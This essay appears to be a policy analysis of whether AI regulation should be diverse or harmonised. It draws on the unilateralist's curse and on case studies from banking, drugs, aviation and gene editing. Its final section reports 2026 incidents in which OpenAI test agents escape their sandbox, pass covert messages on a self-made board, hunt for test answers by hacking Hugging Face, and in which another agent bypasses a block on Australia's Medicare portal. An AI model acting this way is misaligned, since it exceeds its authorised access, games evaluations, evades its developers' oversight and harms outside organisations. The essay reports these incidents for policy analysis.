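Sah and Stiglitz wrote about firms and bureaus choosing projects. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) found the same pattern among people who all want what is best for everyone. In one of their examples, any of the world's twenty most technologically advanced nations can cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide against it, but one thinks the benefits outweigh the drawbacks and cools the planet anyway. Bostrom and his colleagues call this tendency for somebody to go ahead too often the *unilateralist's curse*.

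In their model, an initiative has a true value V, and each of N agents estimates it with an independent random error. An agent acts if its own estimate is positive. If F is the cumulative distribution of the errors, the probability that at least one agent acts on a harmful initiative is

1 − F(−V)^N.

If errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and the true value is −1, a single agent mistakes the harmful initiative for a good one 16% of the time, but the chance that at least one of five agents does is 58%. No agent in the model is selfish, and each is as likely to underestimate the value as to overestimate it. The group still leans toward action because its most optimistic member decides.

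Bostrom and colleagues contrast this with Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about voting. If people are right more often than not and err independently, a larger group makes better collective judgements. But the highest individual estimate also moves further above the truth as the group grows. Having five regulators with different views therefore helps if they pool their judgements, but is dangerous if each can act alone.

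The curse can also arise, in a milder form, when the initiative is reversible, because people waste resources undoing each other's actions and some damage may occur before anyone notices. One of the paper's historical cases, the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia, could not be undone. Many people could have introduced them, and in 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two for hunting. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

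The reverse of the curse occurs when any one agent can block an initiative. The most pessimistic member then decides, and good initiatives fail too often. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of vetoes in the UN Security Council, and the last row of the table above shows the same problem. The curse is therefore a reason to take the decision away from whichever member holds the most extreme view, but it is not in itself a reason to give every country a veto over AI.

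Their remedy is a *principle of conformity*. An agent who cares about the common good, and who could act or block alone, should become less likely to do so, to the point where the group is no longer expected to act too often or too seldom. They describe several ways to follow it:

- Agents can share their evidence and reasoning before deciding. This may fail because communication is expensive, because the information is itself dangerous, or because people still disagree afterwards.
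- Each agent can correct its own estimate by imagining that it is the only one in favour. In a version of the model where initiatives are as likely to be good as bad, a lone agent should act on any estimate above 0. With two agents the threshold rises to 0.54, and with four it rises to 1.
- Agents can keep their own opinions but let the group decide, for which the slogan is "comply in action, defy in thought". They might hold a vote, follow existing law, or, as American microbiologists did in 1974 with recombinant DNA research, stop until they have agreed on rules.

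Following existing law is not enough of a safeguard when one country's permission can expose everyone. Bostrom and colleagues point out that where no international law applies, deferring to national laws only shifts the unilateralist's curse from individual actors to nations, because the nation with the most favourable view of an initiative is the most likely to allow it. An AI company could obey every law that applies to it and still expose the world to a danger that most governments had banned.

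### Would governments hold back?

Bostrom and colleagues raise the objection that history does not clearly support their own principle. Much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whom the institutions of their day tried to suppress. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most people with the same access presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a critical essay, adds others, including Harriet Tubman and the doctor Ignaz Semmelweis. It argues that conformity, loyalty and punishment already hold people back from acting alone, so a general principle of conformity would slow progress further.

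Bostrom and colleagues answer that successful mavericks may be more memorable than unsuccessful ones. They add that the curse could have done some good in the past by offsetting excessive deference to authority, but could still be a problem where that deference has weakened.

The historical objection applies well to wrongful bans. A country that permits a useful technology when all the others forbid it is in the maverick's position, and Howell values diversity for this benefit. The objection applies less well to wrongful permissions that could cause a global catastrophe. Ellsberg and Tubman faced courts and police who could punish them, but no court has authority over a government that permits a dangerous activity under its own law. The historical record also cannot include a failure that left nobody to write history, so the mostly good results from past mavericks are weak evidence about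 risks of that kind. The essay itself makes an exception for weapons technology, accepting that it warrants particular caution.

A more technical reply is that the curse affects only agents who naively act on their own estimates. In the five-regime example, a regulator whose own review is favourable would at first think the activity 98% likely to be safe. But its permission changes the outcome only if the other four regimes have all banned the activity. If it treats those bans as honest, independent evidence, the probability falls to 44%, and it should permit the activity only if the catastrophe would be less than 0.8 times as bad as the lost benefit. The same threshold applies to adding a fifth regime, because in both cases the fifth permission matters only when the other four regimes have banned the activity.

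If all five regulators reason like this, a ban is no longer clear evidence that the regulator found a danger, because it may only have been deferring to the others. Rational regulators would settle on partial restraint. When C is ten times B, the best strategy that all five can share without communicating is to permit the activity in about 58% of the cases where their own review is favourable. Wrongful permissions then fall from 41% to 26%, and wrongful bans rise to about 7%. The expected loss is 0.32, which is lower than the single rulebook's 0.37, whereas five regulators that ignored the curse would do worse than the single rulebook.

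Such restraint can be stable when the agents have identical preferences, so that they agree on how good or bad every outcome would be. Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist’s Curse*, proves that the best strategy such identical agents can share is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that none of them can improve the outcome by changing its own behaviour alone. He also shows that when the strategy is probabilistic, as in the 58% example, the equilibrium is weak, because one agent can abandon its restraint without making the expected outcome worse. If all five did so, the expected loss would rise to 0.41.

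Real governments do not share the same preferences, and a weak equilibrium breaks down easily. If the other four regulators hold back, one that starts permitting everything it judges safe does no harm on average, so even a small private advantage is enough to tempt it. A country that hosts AI companies has larger advantages to gain, such as tax revenue and military power. These may grow as other countries hold back, because its companies face less competition. Other countries' bans, which ought to make a government doubt its own judgement, would then also make permission more profitable.

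Sah and Stiglitz found a related problem even among identical firms. A firm in a polyarchy knows that another firm has already rejected some of the projects it sees, so in their worked case it sets a stricter standard than a bureau in a hierarchy would. A government could likewise be more cautious about an AI developer that another country has turned away. But a firm that considers only its own profit will not generally choose the standard that is best for all the firms together, so its extra caution may not be enough.

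Competition between states could remove the caution. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that governments that loosen their AI rules to gain an edge do not strengthen their national security, even in the medium term, and magnify the risks to everyone. If that is right, a government that understood its own interests would show some restraint even if it cared about no one else's, but the paper warns that governments believe deregulation will make them more secure.

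Some governments may also permit an activity because they value its results differently. A reader commenting on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* notes that the original argument assumes agents who aim at the common good, and that it doesn't otherwise follow that somebody will act too often. This is a fair point about what counts as too often, but the probability that somebody acts still depends only on how likely each government is to permit the activity and how closely their decisions are linked. Differences in values do weaken the proposed remedies, because a government that permits something for that reason has no reason to change its mind when it learns that others have estimated the risk differently.

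In the later *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) accepts the argument but offers a reason for optimism that does not require rational or altruistic governments. He doubts that a single city would ever begin a project to cool the planet while the rest of the world objected. Countries have long experience of negotiating over shared problems such as pollution, and these negotiations also make them share their estimates of costs and benefits. He thinks the curse is most serious where society has no protective measures, which includes rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies. He names future AI, as opposed to the AI of 2016, as an example of all three.

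His account also depends on which country dissents. The negotiations he describes continue until all the powerful parties accept the result, at least grudgingly, and the remaining objectors are weak and few enough to overrule. Such an agreement would restrain a small country that hoped to attract AI developers with loose rules, but it would do much less to restrain the United States or China, whose developers make most of the notable AI models.

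## What happened in other fields when regulators differed or agreed?

Banking, drugs, aircraft and gene editing provide some evidence of how often different regulators make the same mistake and how far the harm spreads, but it is mixed.

### Banking under the Basel accords

A bank's capital is, roughly, the money its shareholders have at stake, and it absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. Countries once set their own capital requirements, and in the 1980s the differences between them made it hard for any one country to raise its own. According to Levinson (2010), in *Faulty Basel*, Congress wanted the big American banks to hold more capital after Mexico's debt default damaged them. The banks objected that they would lose business to Japanese competitors, whose regulators let them lend with very little capital. The United States and Britain settled on common rules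 in 1986, and Japan joined them. In 1988 the Basel Committee, a group of central bankers and bank supervisors from the leading economies, adopted a weaker version. The accord therefore addressed a problem much like the one Marwala fears in AI, where lax rules at home become a competitive advantage.

The accord required a bank to hold capital equal to 8% of its assets, after multiplying each asset by a weight that was supposed to reflect its risk. Loans to companies had a weight of 100%, home mortgages 50% and government bonds 0%. The capital charge on a $1,000 mortgage was therefore

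$1,000 × 50% × 8% = $40.

A bank needed $80 of capital for a $1,000 loan to a company. Later rules gave a weight of only 20% to mortgage-backed securities with good credit ratings. These securities pay investors out of the repayments on a large pool of home loans. A bank needed just $16 of capital to hold $1,000 of them, so the $40 required for a $1,000 mortgage could support $2,500 of securities. A 1.6% fall in the securities' value would use up all the capital held against them.

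These figures come from Roberta Romano's *Pitfalls of Global Harmonization of Systemic Risk Regulation* (2019). Romano, a law professor at Yale, argues that the Basel accords led banks around the world to hold the same assets, which turned a regulatory error into a global crisis. She accepts that the low risk weight for mortgages was reasonable in the 1980s, when mortgages went to people with good credit. By the mid-2000s, many mortgage pools contained subprime loans, which went to people with poor credit and depended on house prices continuing to rise. Rating agencies gave securities based on these loans the same grades as before, so a bank could earn the higher return on subprime loans without holding more capital.

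Banks paid for many of these securities with short-term borrowing that they expected to renew indefinitely. When subprime defaults rose, lenders could not tell which banks held the bad loans, so they stopped renewing. The banks had to sell assets, which pushed prices down and forced further sales. Many banks also sold the same assets at the same time because they used similar risk models.

Romano's best evidence comes from comparing banks with other investors. Before the crisis, banks on average held more mortgage-backed securities, in more concentrated amounts, than insurers, pension funds, mutual funds or hedge funds, none of which had the same capital incentive to buy them. She infers that investors without the incentive did not think the securities were worth having. But she also notes that banks created the securities and held them while waiting for buyers. Banks would therefore probably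 have held many of them under any rule.

At the start of 2007, commercial banks were sponsoring $714 billion of dollar-denominated asset-backed commercial paper, a form of short-term debt secured on pools of loans. Banks from outside the United States sponsored $412 billion of it. In a lecture covered by the Global Network for Advanced Management's *Is Making Banks Follow the Same Rules a Bad Idea?*, Romano said that if banks worldwide had not had these incentives, "maybe the crisis would have been contained in the U.S."

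Banks might have crowded into the same assets even without the accord, so Romano was right to say "maybe". Goodhart and Wagner point out that banks have a reason to take similar risks even without a common rule, since governments are likely to rescue them if they all fail together. Romano accepts this but replies that the accord still gave banks common assets to converge on. It also drew them towards the assets that required the least capital, where a fall in prices would do the most damage.

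Her own account also describes ways the crisis could have spread without banks holding the same assets. Banks stopped lending to each other because they did not know who was exposed, and investors began to worry about other countries with housing booms. Different capital rules would probably have left fewer foreign banks holding American mortgages, but they would not have prevented the lending freeze or the worry about other countries.

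Levinson also criticises Basel II, the revised accord of 2004, for not requiring strong rules on liquidity, the ready cash a bank needs to pay what falls due. Hardly any country had such rules, and some institutions that looked well capitalised ran out of cash when short-term lending dried up. He thinks the common definition of capital made banking less safe too, because some countries had previously required a stricter one and the accord made a more lenient one the norm.

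Correcting a shared rule was slow as well. The committee began work on Basel II in 1998 and took six years to approve it. Its members operate by consensus, and their number grew from 12 in the 1970s to 27 by 2010. Romano suspects that American regulators were less inclined to reconsider the treatment of subprime loans because they knew how hard it would be to revise the international standard. In *For Diversity in the International Regulation of Financial Institutions* (2014), she proposed keeping the accords but letting countries depart from them after a review by other members.

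### How much of the rule was really shared?

The crisis began in the United States, which had barely started to apply Basel II. Panic over mortgage securities had been under way since the summer of 2007. According to *Basel II in the United States* (Eubanks, 2008), the American rule took effect on 1 April 2008 and was expected to bind only 11 of the largest banks, while most others could stay with the 1988 system. Even those 11 could not switch that day, because the Federal Reserve (2007) had said that each must first complete four quarters of a "parallel run", calculating its capital under both the old and new rules. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, reported on 3 March 2008 that none had given notice of starting on the first possible date. The OCC's *Comptroller Dugan Tells International Bankers that Basel II U.S. Implementation* (2008)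 adds that banks had until April 2011 to begin the transition that followed the parallel run. A legal briefing on Mondaq explains that American regulators were still replacing a modified version of the 1988 rules in July 2013.

Basel II therefore cannot explain why American banks held so many mortgage securities. The 1988 accord remains a plausible part of the explanation, because it already gave mortgages a favourable weight. The $16 charge is harder to attribute to the accord, because the United States had introduced its own rule letting banks rely on credit ratings for securitised assets, as Romano mentions in a footnote. American regulators and the Basel Committee thus adopted much the same policy separately.

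Regulators in several countries also relied on the same few rating agencies. The *June Oversight Report* (2010) of the Congressional Oversight Panel, which Congress set up to monitor the financial rescue, notes that three agencies produced 98% of the ratings issued by firms registered with the American securities regulator. Even without the Basel Committee, regulators in different countries could have made the same error by trusting the same mistaken ratings.

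One important difference between the regimes was that American banks also had to satisfy a leverage ratio, which limits total borrowing regardless of how risky the assets are supposed to be. Romano cites the economist Ashoka Mody's finding that European banks, which had no such limit and were moving to Basel II's lower requirements, had borrowed more heavily before the crisis and were in worse condition after it. She thinks a simple leverage ratio is safer to harmonise than risk weights because it doesn't steer banks towards any particular asset. On this view, the danger comes from common rules that make everyone behave alike, which not all common rules do.

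Romano acknowledges that American regulators were also free to demand more capital against subprime mortgages. They chose not to, partly because politicians of both parties wanted more people on low incomes to own homes. The United States therefore got no protection from its legal right to differ from other countries.

### AIG and the gaps between regimes

The American insurer AIG nearly collapsed because of a subsidiary in London, AIG Financial Products. The unit sold credit default swaps, contracts in which the seller pays the buyer if a loan or bond defaults. Its swaps covered $527 billion of debt at their peak in 2007. When the mortgage market fell, AIG's customers demanded cash as security, and the company could not raise enough. On 16 September 2008 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York lent it $85 billion, and total government support reached $182 billion.

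More than 100 countries were involved in supervising parts of AIG, according to *Statement of Michael E. Finn on American International Group* (Finn, 2010). Finn was a regional director at the Office of Thrift Supervision, a small American agency for savings banks. The agency was responsible for the group as a whole because AIG owned a savings bank, which held 0.14% of the group's assets. By law, the agency's main concern was to protect that bank. Congress had exempted swaps from oversight by the two main American market regulators in 2000.

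In January 2007, the French banking regulator, which coordinated the supervision of AIG's European business, decided that American supervision was equivalent to Europe's. Finn points out that the decision gave his agency no new powers. The Congressional Oversight Panel reports that it exempted the London unit from British and other European oversight, except where the unit's activities affected Banque AIG, a French subsidiary. Banque AIG's French approval allowed it to open a London branch. The Independent's *AIG London unit not regulated by FSA* reported that the London unit was registered in Delaware and outside the control of Britain's financial regulator.

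A failure of AIG would have hurt banks well beyond the United States. *Regulatory Capital Transactions*, an internal AIG memorandum (Habayeb, 2008), records that Banque AIG sold swaps on mortgages and company loans, mainly to European institutions. The buyers wanted them because the protection let banks hold less capital. AIG put the amount outstanding at $192.6 billion in March 2009. According to The Royal Gazette, if AIG had failed, the Dutch bank ABN Amro might have had to raise $3.5 billion, and Danske Bank would have lost up to $2.1 billion in capital relief. The banks' home regulators could do little about this because they did not supervise the company that provided the protection.

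Financial Products had decided in December 2005 to stop selling swaps on subprime securities, more than a year before the French decision, so European oversight in 2007 could at most have made it deal sooner with contracts it already had. The Panel also doubts that more coherent regulation would have prevented the build-up of risks that AIG's own managers did not understand. A shared rule even created part of the demand for the swaps, because European banks bought them to reduce the capital they had to hold under the common Basel rules. AIG is good evidence that a firm can go without proper oversight when each regulator relies on another to watch it, but weaker evidence that one worldwide financial regulator would have noticed the danger.

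Iceland's bank failures are a simpler example of harm crossing a border. Levinson recounts that Icelandic regulators let their fast-growing banks take deposits in Britain and the Netherlands. When the banks failed, Iceland's government refused to repay those depositors, and in March 2010 its voters rejected a plan to compensate them. The depositors had borne the risk of Iceland's bank supervision, though its government was not accountable to them.

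### Thalidomide

The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in October 1957, and the Distillers Company brought it to Britain in April 1958. Doctors also gave it to pregnant women for nausea. Neither country then required a company to prove a new medicine's safety to a national regulator before selling it, so thalidomide reached the market largely because nobody was responsible for refusing it.

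The United States had required proof that a drug was safe since 1938, after a poisonous medicine killed more than 100 people. The American company Merrell applied to sell thalidomide in September 1960. Frances Kelsey, a new reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), thought the evidence of its safety was inadequate. The drug would be approved automatically unless the agency objected within 60 days, so she kept sending the application back as incomplete. Early in 1961 she read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a doctor whose patients had developed nerve damage after taking thalidomide for months. She then asked Merrell whether the drug was safe in pregnancy, and the company could not show that it was.

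In November 1961 a Hamburg paediatrician, Widukind Lenz, linked thalidomide to a wave of babies born with missing or shortened limbs. Grünenthal withdrew the drug within days, Distillers soon followed, and Merrell gave up its US application in March 1962. An estimated 5,000 children were affected in West Germany and 2,000 in Britain, where around half died within months of birth. The FDA counted 17 in the United States. The US had more than three times West Germany's population, so a similar rate of harm would have affected roughly 16,000 American children.

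The United States still had some cases, partly because the law let Merrell distribute the drug without FDA permission for what the company described as clinical trials. It gave doctors more than 2.5 million tablets while its application was pending. Other women obtained the drug abroad. Some researchers and survivors believe the true American total is higher than 17. Even so, thalidomide had to reach pregnant women as a physical pill, so a country could prevent nearly all the harm within its borders by keeping the drug out of pharmacies.

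Thalidomide is probably the best case for regulatory diversity as insurance. The US refusal to approve the drug protected Americans, though not people elsewhere, and governments could see from the contrast between countries which kind of rule had worked. Britain set up a committee to review new drugs in 1963 and passed a full licensing law in 1968. But countries did not share the protection equally. Kelsey's question about pregnancy rested on evidence from British patients, and Lenz found the cause because West German mothers had taken the drug. The United States was like the district in Callander and Harstad's model that waits while its neighbour runs an experiment, which in this case was disastrous.

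The American rule would have prevented almost all of the harm if it had applied everywhere, but governments choosing a common rule in 1957 might not have chosen it, since most countries had nothing like it. Strict rules can also delay useful drugs. Congress tightened the law in 1962, requiring companies to prove that their drugs were effective as well as safe. In the 1970s the pharmacologist William Wardell compared Britain with the United States and found that several useful drugs had reached British patients years earlier. He could measure this "drug lag" only because Britain had permitted the drugs.

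The FDA later approved thalidomide for a painful complication of leprosy in 1998 and for a cancer of the bone marrow in 2006, with strict controls to prevent its use in pregnancy. A permanent worldwide ban in 1962 would have wrongly denied those patients the drug.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation authorities are legally separate but rely heavily on each other. The authority in the manufacturer's home country normally certifies a new airliner, and others check selected features without repeating the whole review. This avoids a lot of duplicated work, and safety improved over a long period under this system. When the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the first version of Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017, most of the world accepted its judgement. The FAA had itself left much of the detailed checking to Boeing employees.

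The Boeing 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could repeatedly push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Boeing left it out of the pilots' manual. On 29 October 2018, a faulty reading triggered the software on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA ordered airlines to remind crews how to respond and allowed the MAX to keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. In an internal analysis that December, which a congressional committee later released, the FAA estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nothing changed.

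Other authorities left the aircraft flying too. They had the same evidence from the Lion Air crash, but most depended on the FAA and Boeing to interpret it. On 10 March 2019 the same software forced down an Ethiopian Airlines flight soon after it left Addis Ababa, killing another 157 people.

China and Indonesia ordered their airlines to ground the MAX the next day. Singapore, Australia, Britain, the European Union and many others followed on 12 March, while the FAA still said it had no basis for grounding the aircraft. Canada acted on the morning of 13 March, and the United States followed that afternoon. The FAA attributed its decision to new evidence from the crash site and to satellite tracking data. It is hard to know how much the agency's growing isolation also mattered.

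Each of these governments controls its own airspace, so none needed American permission to ban the MAX. China could keep the plane out while the FAA still considered it safe, and that was enough to prevent a crash there. But a national ban would not have protected citizens who boarded a MAX in a country that still allowed it, and the passengers and crew on the Ethiopian flight came from more than 30 countries.

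In terms of the earlier formula, the correlation between regulators' errors was close to 1 for the two years after certification, then fell sharply within three days. Having formally separate regulators did not protect the people on the two flights. It began to help only when authorities stopped deferring to the FAA and judged for themselves, and it helped quickly because the harm was contained and a grounding is easy to reverse. If a regulator grounds a safe aircraft by mistake, some flights are cancelled and it can lift the grounding the following week.

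The authorities then stayed more independent. The FAA let the MAX return to service in November 2020. The European regulator did its own review and approved the aircraft in January 2021 with some extra conditions, and Chinese airlines resumed passenger flights with it only in January 2023. The Chinese delay may have been excessive, and relations with Washington may have contributed to it, but the cost fell mainly on Boeing and Chinese airlines, while passengers elsewhere could fly on the corrected aircraft.

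### Gene-edited babies

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. He had tried to disable the gene for CCR5, a protein HIV uses to enter cells, so that the children would resist infection. A third child from the same project was born the following year. Changes made to an embryo can appear in every cell of the body, including eggs and sperm, so the children may pass them on.

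Many countries already prohibited starting a pregnancy with a genetically altered embryo. British law forbade it, as did a 1997 European convention that more than two dozen countries had ratified, and the US Congress had barred the FDA from considering applications to do it. China's health ministry had also prohibited it in 2003 guidelines, but these carried no criminal penalties and relied heavily on hospitals and their ethics committees for enforcement.

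He Jiankui's team got around these checks. A court in Shenzhen later found that the team had forged an ethics approval. Other men also gave blood in place of the fathers, whose HIV would have disqualified them from fertility treatment. The editing used CRISPR, a cheap and widely available laboratory tool, and the rest was ordinary fertility treatment. Several American scientists had heard about the plan beforehand, and some advised against it, but none prevented it. China's regime was the weakest here because of its enforcement, and the bans in other countries had no effect on what happened in Shenzhen.

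In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan for practising medicine illegally. Two colleagues received shorter sentences. Prosecutors had to rely on this charge because no law dealt specifically with gene-edited babies. China then adopted a new Civil Code, in force from January 2021, which requires research on human genes and embryos to respect health, ethics and the public interest. Since March 2021 it has also been a crime to implant a gene-edited embryo in a person, with up to seven years in prison for the worst cases.

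When one country reforms its rules, other countries still have to act for themselves. In June 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said he wanted to produce more babies with an edited CCR5 gene, and he later turned to a gene that causes deafness. Russian law was unclear on whether this was allowed. The health ministry said going ahead would be premature, and he did not proceed.

The harm stayed small mainly because edited genes can pass only from parents to their descendants, over generations. Each edited child also required a fertility clinic, skilled staff, willing parents and a pregnancy. Other scientists had little to gain from imitating He, who lost his job and went to prison, and almost all of them condemned him. But nobody can reverse the editing in the three children, and its effects on their health may not become clear for decades.

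He Jiankui's experiment therefore supports the opponents of regulatory diversity in one respect, because it shows that poor enforcement in a single jurisdiction is enough for a prohibition to fail. It gives less support to their fear of catastrophe, because the edit could not spread from person to person like an infection. If it had been able to, the lapse in Shenzhen could have exposed everyone.

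### Comparing the cases

None of these mistakes did lasting damage to the whole world, unlike the chemicals that thinned the ozone layer, which governments phased out by treaty. The cases are therefore better evidence about contained and reversible harms than about the failures that worry the opponents most. Each also began with something regulators allowed or failed to prevent. Wrongful bans rarely become famous, although some critics would count the restrictions on nuclear power among them.

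| Case | Who could block the harm? | Did it spread? | Could it be undone? | Which side it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basel and mortgage securities | Each regulator, but only for its own banks | Yes, through shared holdings and lending between banks | Largely, at great cost | Diversity, though banks might have herded anyway |
| AIG's London unit | Mainly American authorities | Yes, to banks that relied on its swaps | Yes, through a public rescue | Opponents, with the doubt that better supervision would have worked |
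| Thalidomide | Each country, at its pharmacies | Very little | Not for the children affected | Diversity |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Each country, in its own airspace | Only where regulators let the aircraft fly | The design could be corrected, but not the deaths | Diversity, provided regulators judge independently |
| Gene-edited babies | China | No, beyond three children and any descendants | Not for the children | Opponents on how bans fail, but not on the scale of harm |

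## For which AI harms does the weakest regime set the outcome?

A government has much more control over a chatbot sold to its citizens than over a model that a company trains abroad. The same difference exists in other technologies. A government could keep thalidomide out of its pharmacies in 1960 and the 737 MAX out of its airspace in 2019, but no foreign government could stop He Jiankui from editing embryos in Shenzhen.

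| Activity | Whose rule usually decides | Who bears the harm if that rule is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Using an AI tool locally, for example to screen job applicants | The place where people use it | Mainly people there |
| Selling one product in many markets | Often the strictest of the large markets | Customers in all those markets |
| Training a model, or using it inside the company | The place where the developer works | Possibly people anywhere |
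| Releasing a model's weights for download | The weakest regime where someone can build and release such a model | Possibly people anywhere, and nobody can recall the copies |

A model's *weights* are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model without its developer's permission.

### Products sold in many markets

The Brussels effect, which the legal scholar Anu Bradford named in 2012, depends partly on how much it costs a company to make several versions of a product. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold give the example of Apple, which moved to USB-C chargers worldwide after the EU made them compulsory.

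Suppose an AI company earns €100 million a year in Europe. Complying with a European rule would cost it €20 million there. Extending the same changes to the rest of the world would cost another €15 million, while maintaining a separate European product would cost another €30 million. Complying everywhere would therefore cost €35 million, complying only in Europe would cost €50 million, and leaving Europe would lose the company €100 million. The company would comply everywhere, even though no other government had adopted the rule. If extending the changes cost €40 million, it would maintain a separate European product. If it earned only €30 million in Europe, it would leave.

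An AI company can easily switch off a feature for users in one country, but training a second frontier model for that country is very expensive, so rules about how a company trains its model should spread further than rules about features. Companies can also stay out of a market. Lancieri and colleagues note that Meta and Apple have delayed or withheld new AI models in Europe, blaming unclear law. The researchers think a Brussels effect for AI is unlikely in the short to medium term, because governments now treat AI as a matter of security and industrial policy.

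Two American state laws are a small example of the strictest rule spreading. Both require developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, and they define it in almost the same words. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) allows 15 days after the developer discovers the incident. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* allows 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Both laws shorten the limit to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. New York's governor had proposed California's 15 days, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), but state legislators won the shorter limit.

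The gap between the two due dates can be wider than the difference between the two time limits. Suppose a developer covered by both laws has good reason on 1 March 2027 to believe that an incident has happened, and confirms it on 10 March. Its report to New York is due by 4 March. Route Fifty reads California's law as applying only once an incident has definitely taken place. On that reading, the California report is due by 25 March, three weeks after the New York one.

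The blogger lockestep1776 argues in *Fifty Legislatures, One Machine* that a developer covered by both laws will obey the shorter limit, so California's longer one already has no practical force. This will probably be true in practice once New York's law takes effect. Legally, though, the two reports go to different offices, and New York's law doesn't require the developer to send California a copy. A developer that has already written the report has little reason to hold it back for three weeks, but California still depends on the developer's goodwill, or on New York's officials choosing to pass the report on.

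The stricter deadline can prevail because an early report satisfies both laws. Companies have a harder problem when one law requires something that another forbids. lockestep1776 gives the example of AI hiring tools and claims that no engineering change can resolve the difference between Texas, which requires proof of intent to discriminate, and Illinois, which also holds employers liable for discriminatory effects. This claim seems too strong, because a tool that passes the Illinois test would usually pass the Texas one as well, unless its maker got it to pass by deliberately treating groups of applicants differently.

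A more powerful government can also stop a strict rule from spreading. Seventeen American states and the District of Columbia adopted at least some of California's car-emission standards, and together they account for 39.7% of new car and light-truck registrations. In June 2025 President Trump signed three resolutions of Congress that revoked federal waivers that California's standards relied on. No legislature has that power over the EU, but *Mutually Assured Deregulation* describes the United States pressing its allies to loosen their AI rules.

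### Training, internal use and released weights

A market with strict rules has much less influence over a model that nobody sells there. New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. If a company trains a model in California and only its own staff there use it, the law does not cover that model, even if it could harm New Yorkers. The EU's AI Act likewise exempts research and testing on a model before it reaches the market.

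California's law covers internal use. By default, large developers must send the state's emergency office a quarterly summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. New York has copied this duty for the models its law covers. But neither state requires a developer to get approval for a training run. California's officials may be the first outside the company to learn of a dangerous internal model, but this law gives them no power to stop the company from using it.

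Governments can try to influence AI development by setting conditions on access to their markets. New York will forbid large developers to operate a frontier model in the state unless they file a disclosure statement, and a stricter government could demand proof of safe training practices before allowing any sales. Such conditions work on companies that need the customers, but have little effect on a developer that gives its weights away or a military laboratory that sells nothing.

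Released weights are the clearest example for opponents of regulatory diversity. A country can forbid its citizens to host or use a downloadable model, and this would reduce contained harms such as fraud by local criminals. But an attacker who wants to disable the country's hospitals can run the model from another country. If the developer later discovers the model is dangerous, it can stop offering the file but cannot delete copies that others have already downloaded.

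### What happened in June and July 2026

Two incidents involving OpenAI's models show how internal work at one company can harm people outside it. The larger one affected Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces it to a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, in which AI agents had to break into software and retrieve a hidden answer. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI ran this model with fewer safeguards than its public products to find out what it could do.

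The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. From May onwards, agents in training runs reached the internet and left each other messages through an internal service for downloading software packages. After heavy agent activity caused an outage, OpenAI rebuilt the service in early July without understanding what the agents had been doing, then restarted the tests. By 8 July agents had set up a new message board. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the board during the incident, 93% were among these 198.

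Some agents searched other companies' computers for answers. On 10 July one found 14 Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. The next day agents used previously unknown security flaws to run commands on Hugging Face's servers, and on 12 July they gained high-level access to several groups of its machines. They ran code on dozens of servers and took what OpenAI calls limited private data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

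Much of this account relies on OpenAI's own statements. Two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published an analysis. But according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. OpenAI says agents took credentials from machines in "four regions" but does not name the countries. The attack is therefore good evidence that one developer's tests can damage another company, but weaker evidence that such harm can cross a border.

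The other incident did cross a border. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent was researching Australian health spending on a statistics portal run by Medicare, the country's public health insurer. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent got around a block on some of the portal's information. It opened non-public files and, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal*, wrote files to an internal server. OpenAI said the agent had seen aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that the company had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor".

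OpenAI says it discovered the breach in August, during a wider review that followed the Hugging Face attack. It told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive about the delay, and that Australia would investigate why its own systems had missed the intrusion.

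American reporting laws would probably not have helped Australia. California's was already in force in June, but most of its definition of a critical safety incident requires death, bodily injury or catastrophic harm, defined as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or over a billion dollars in damage. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face attack arguably belonged in that category, but the Medicare breach almost certainly did not, because the agent bypassed the portal's controls rather than OpenAI's. Even a report to California might not have reached Australia, because the law allows only American officials to receive copies.

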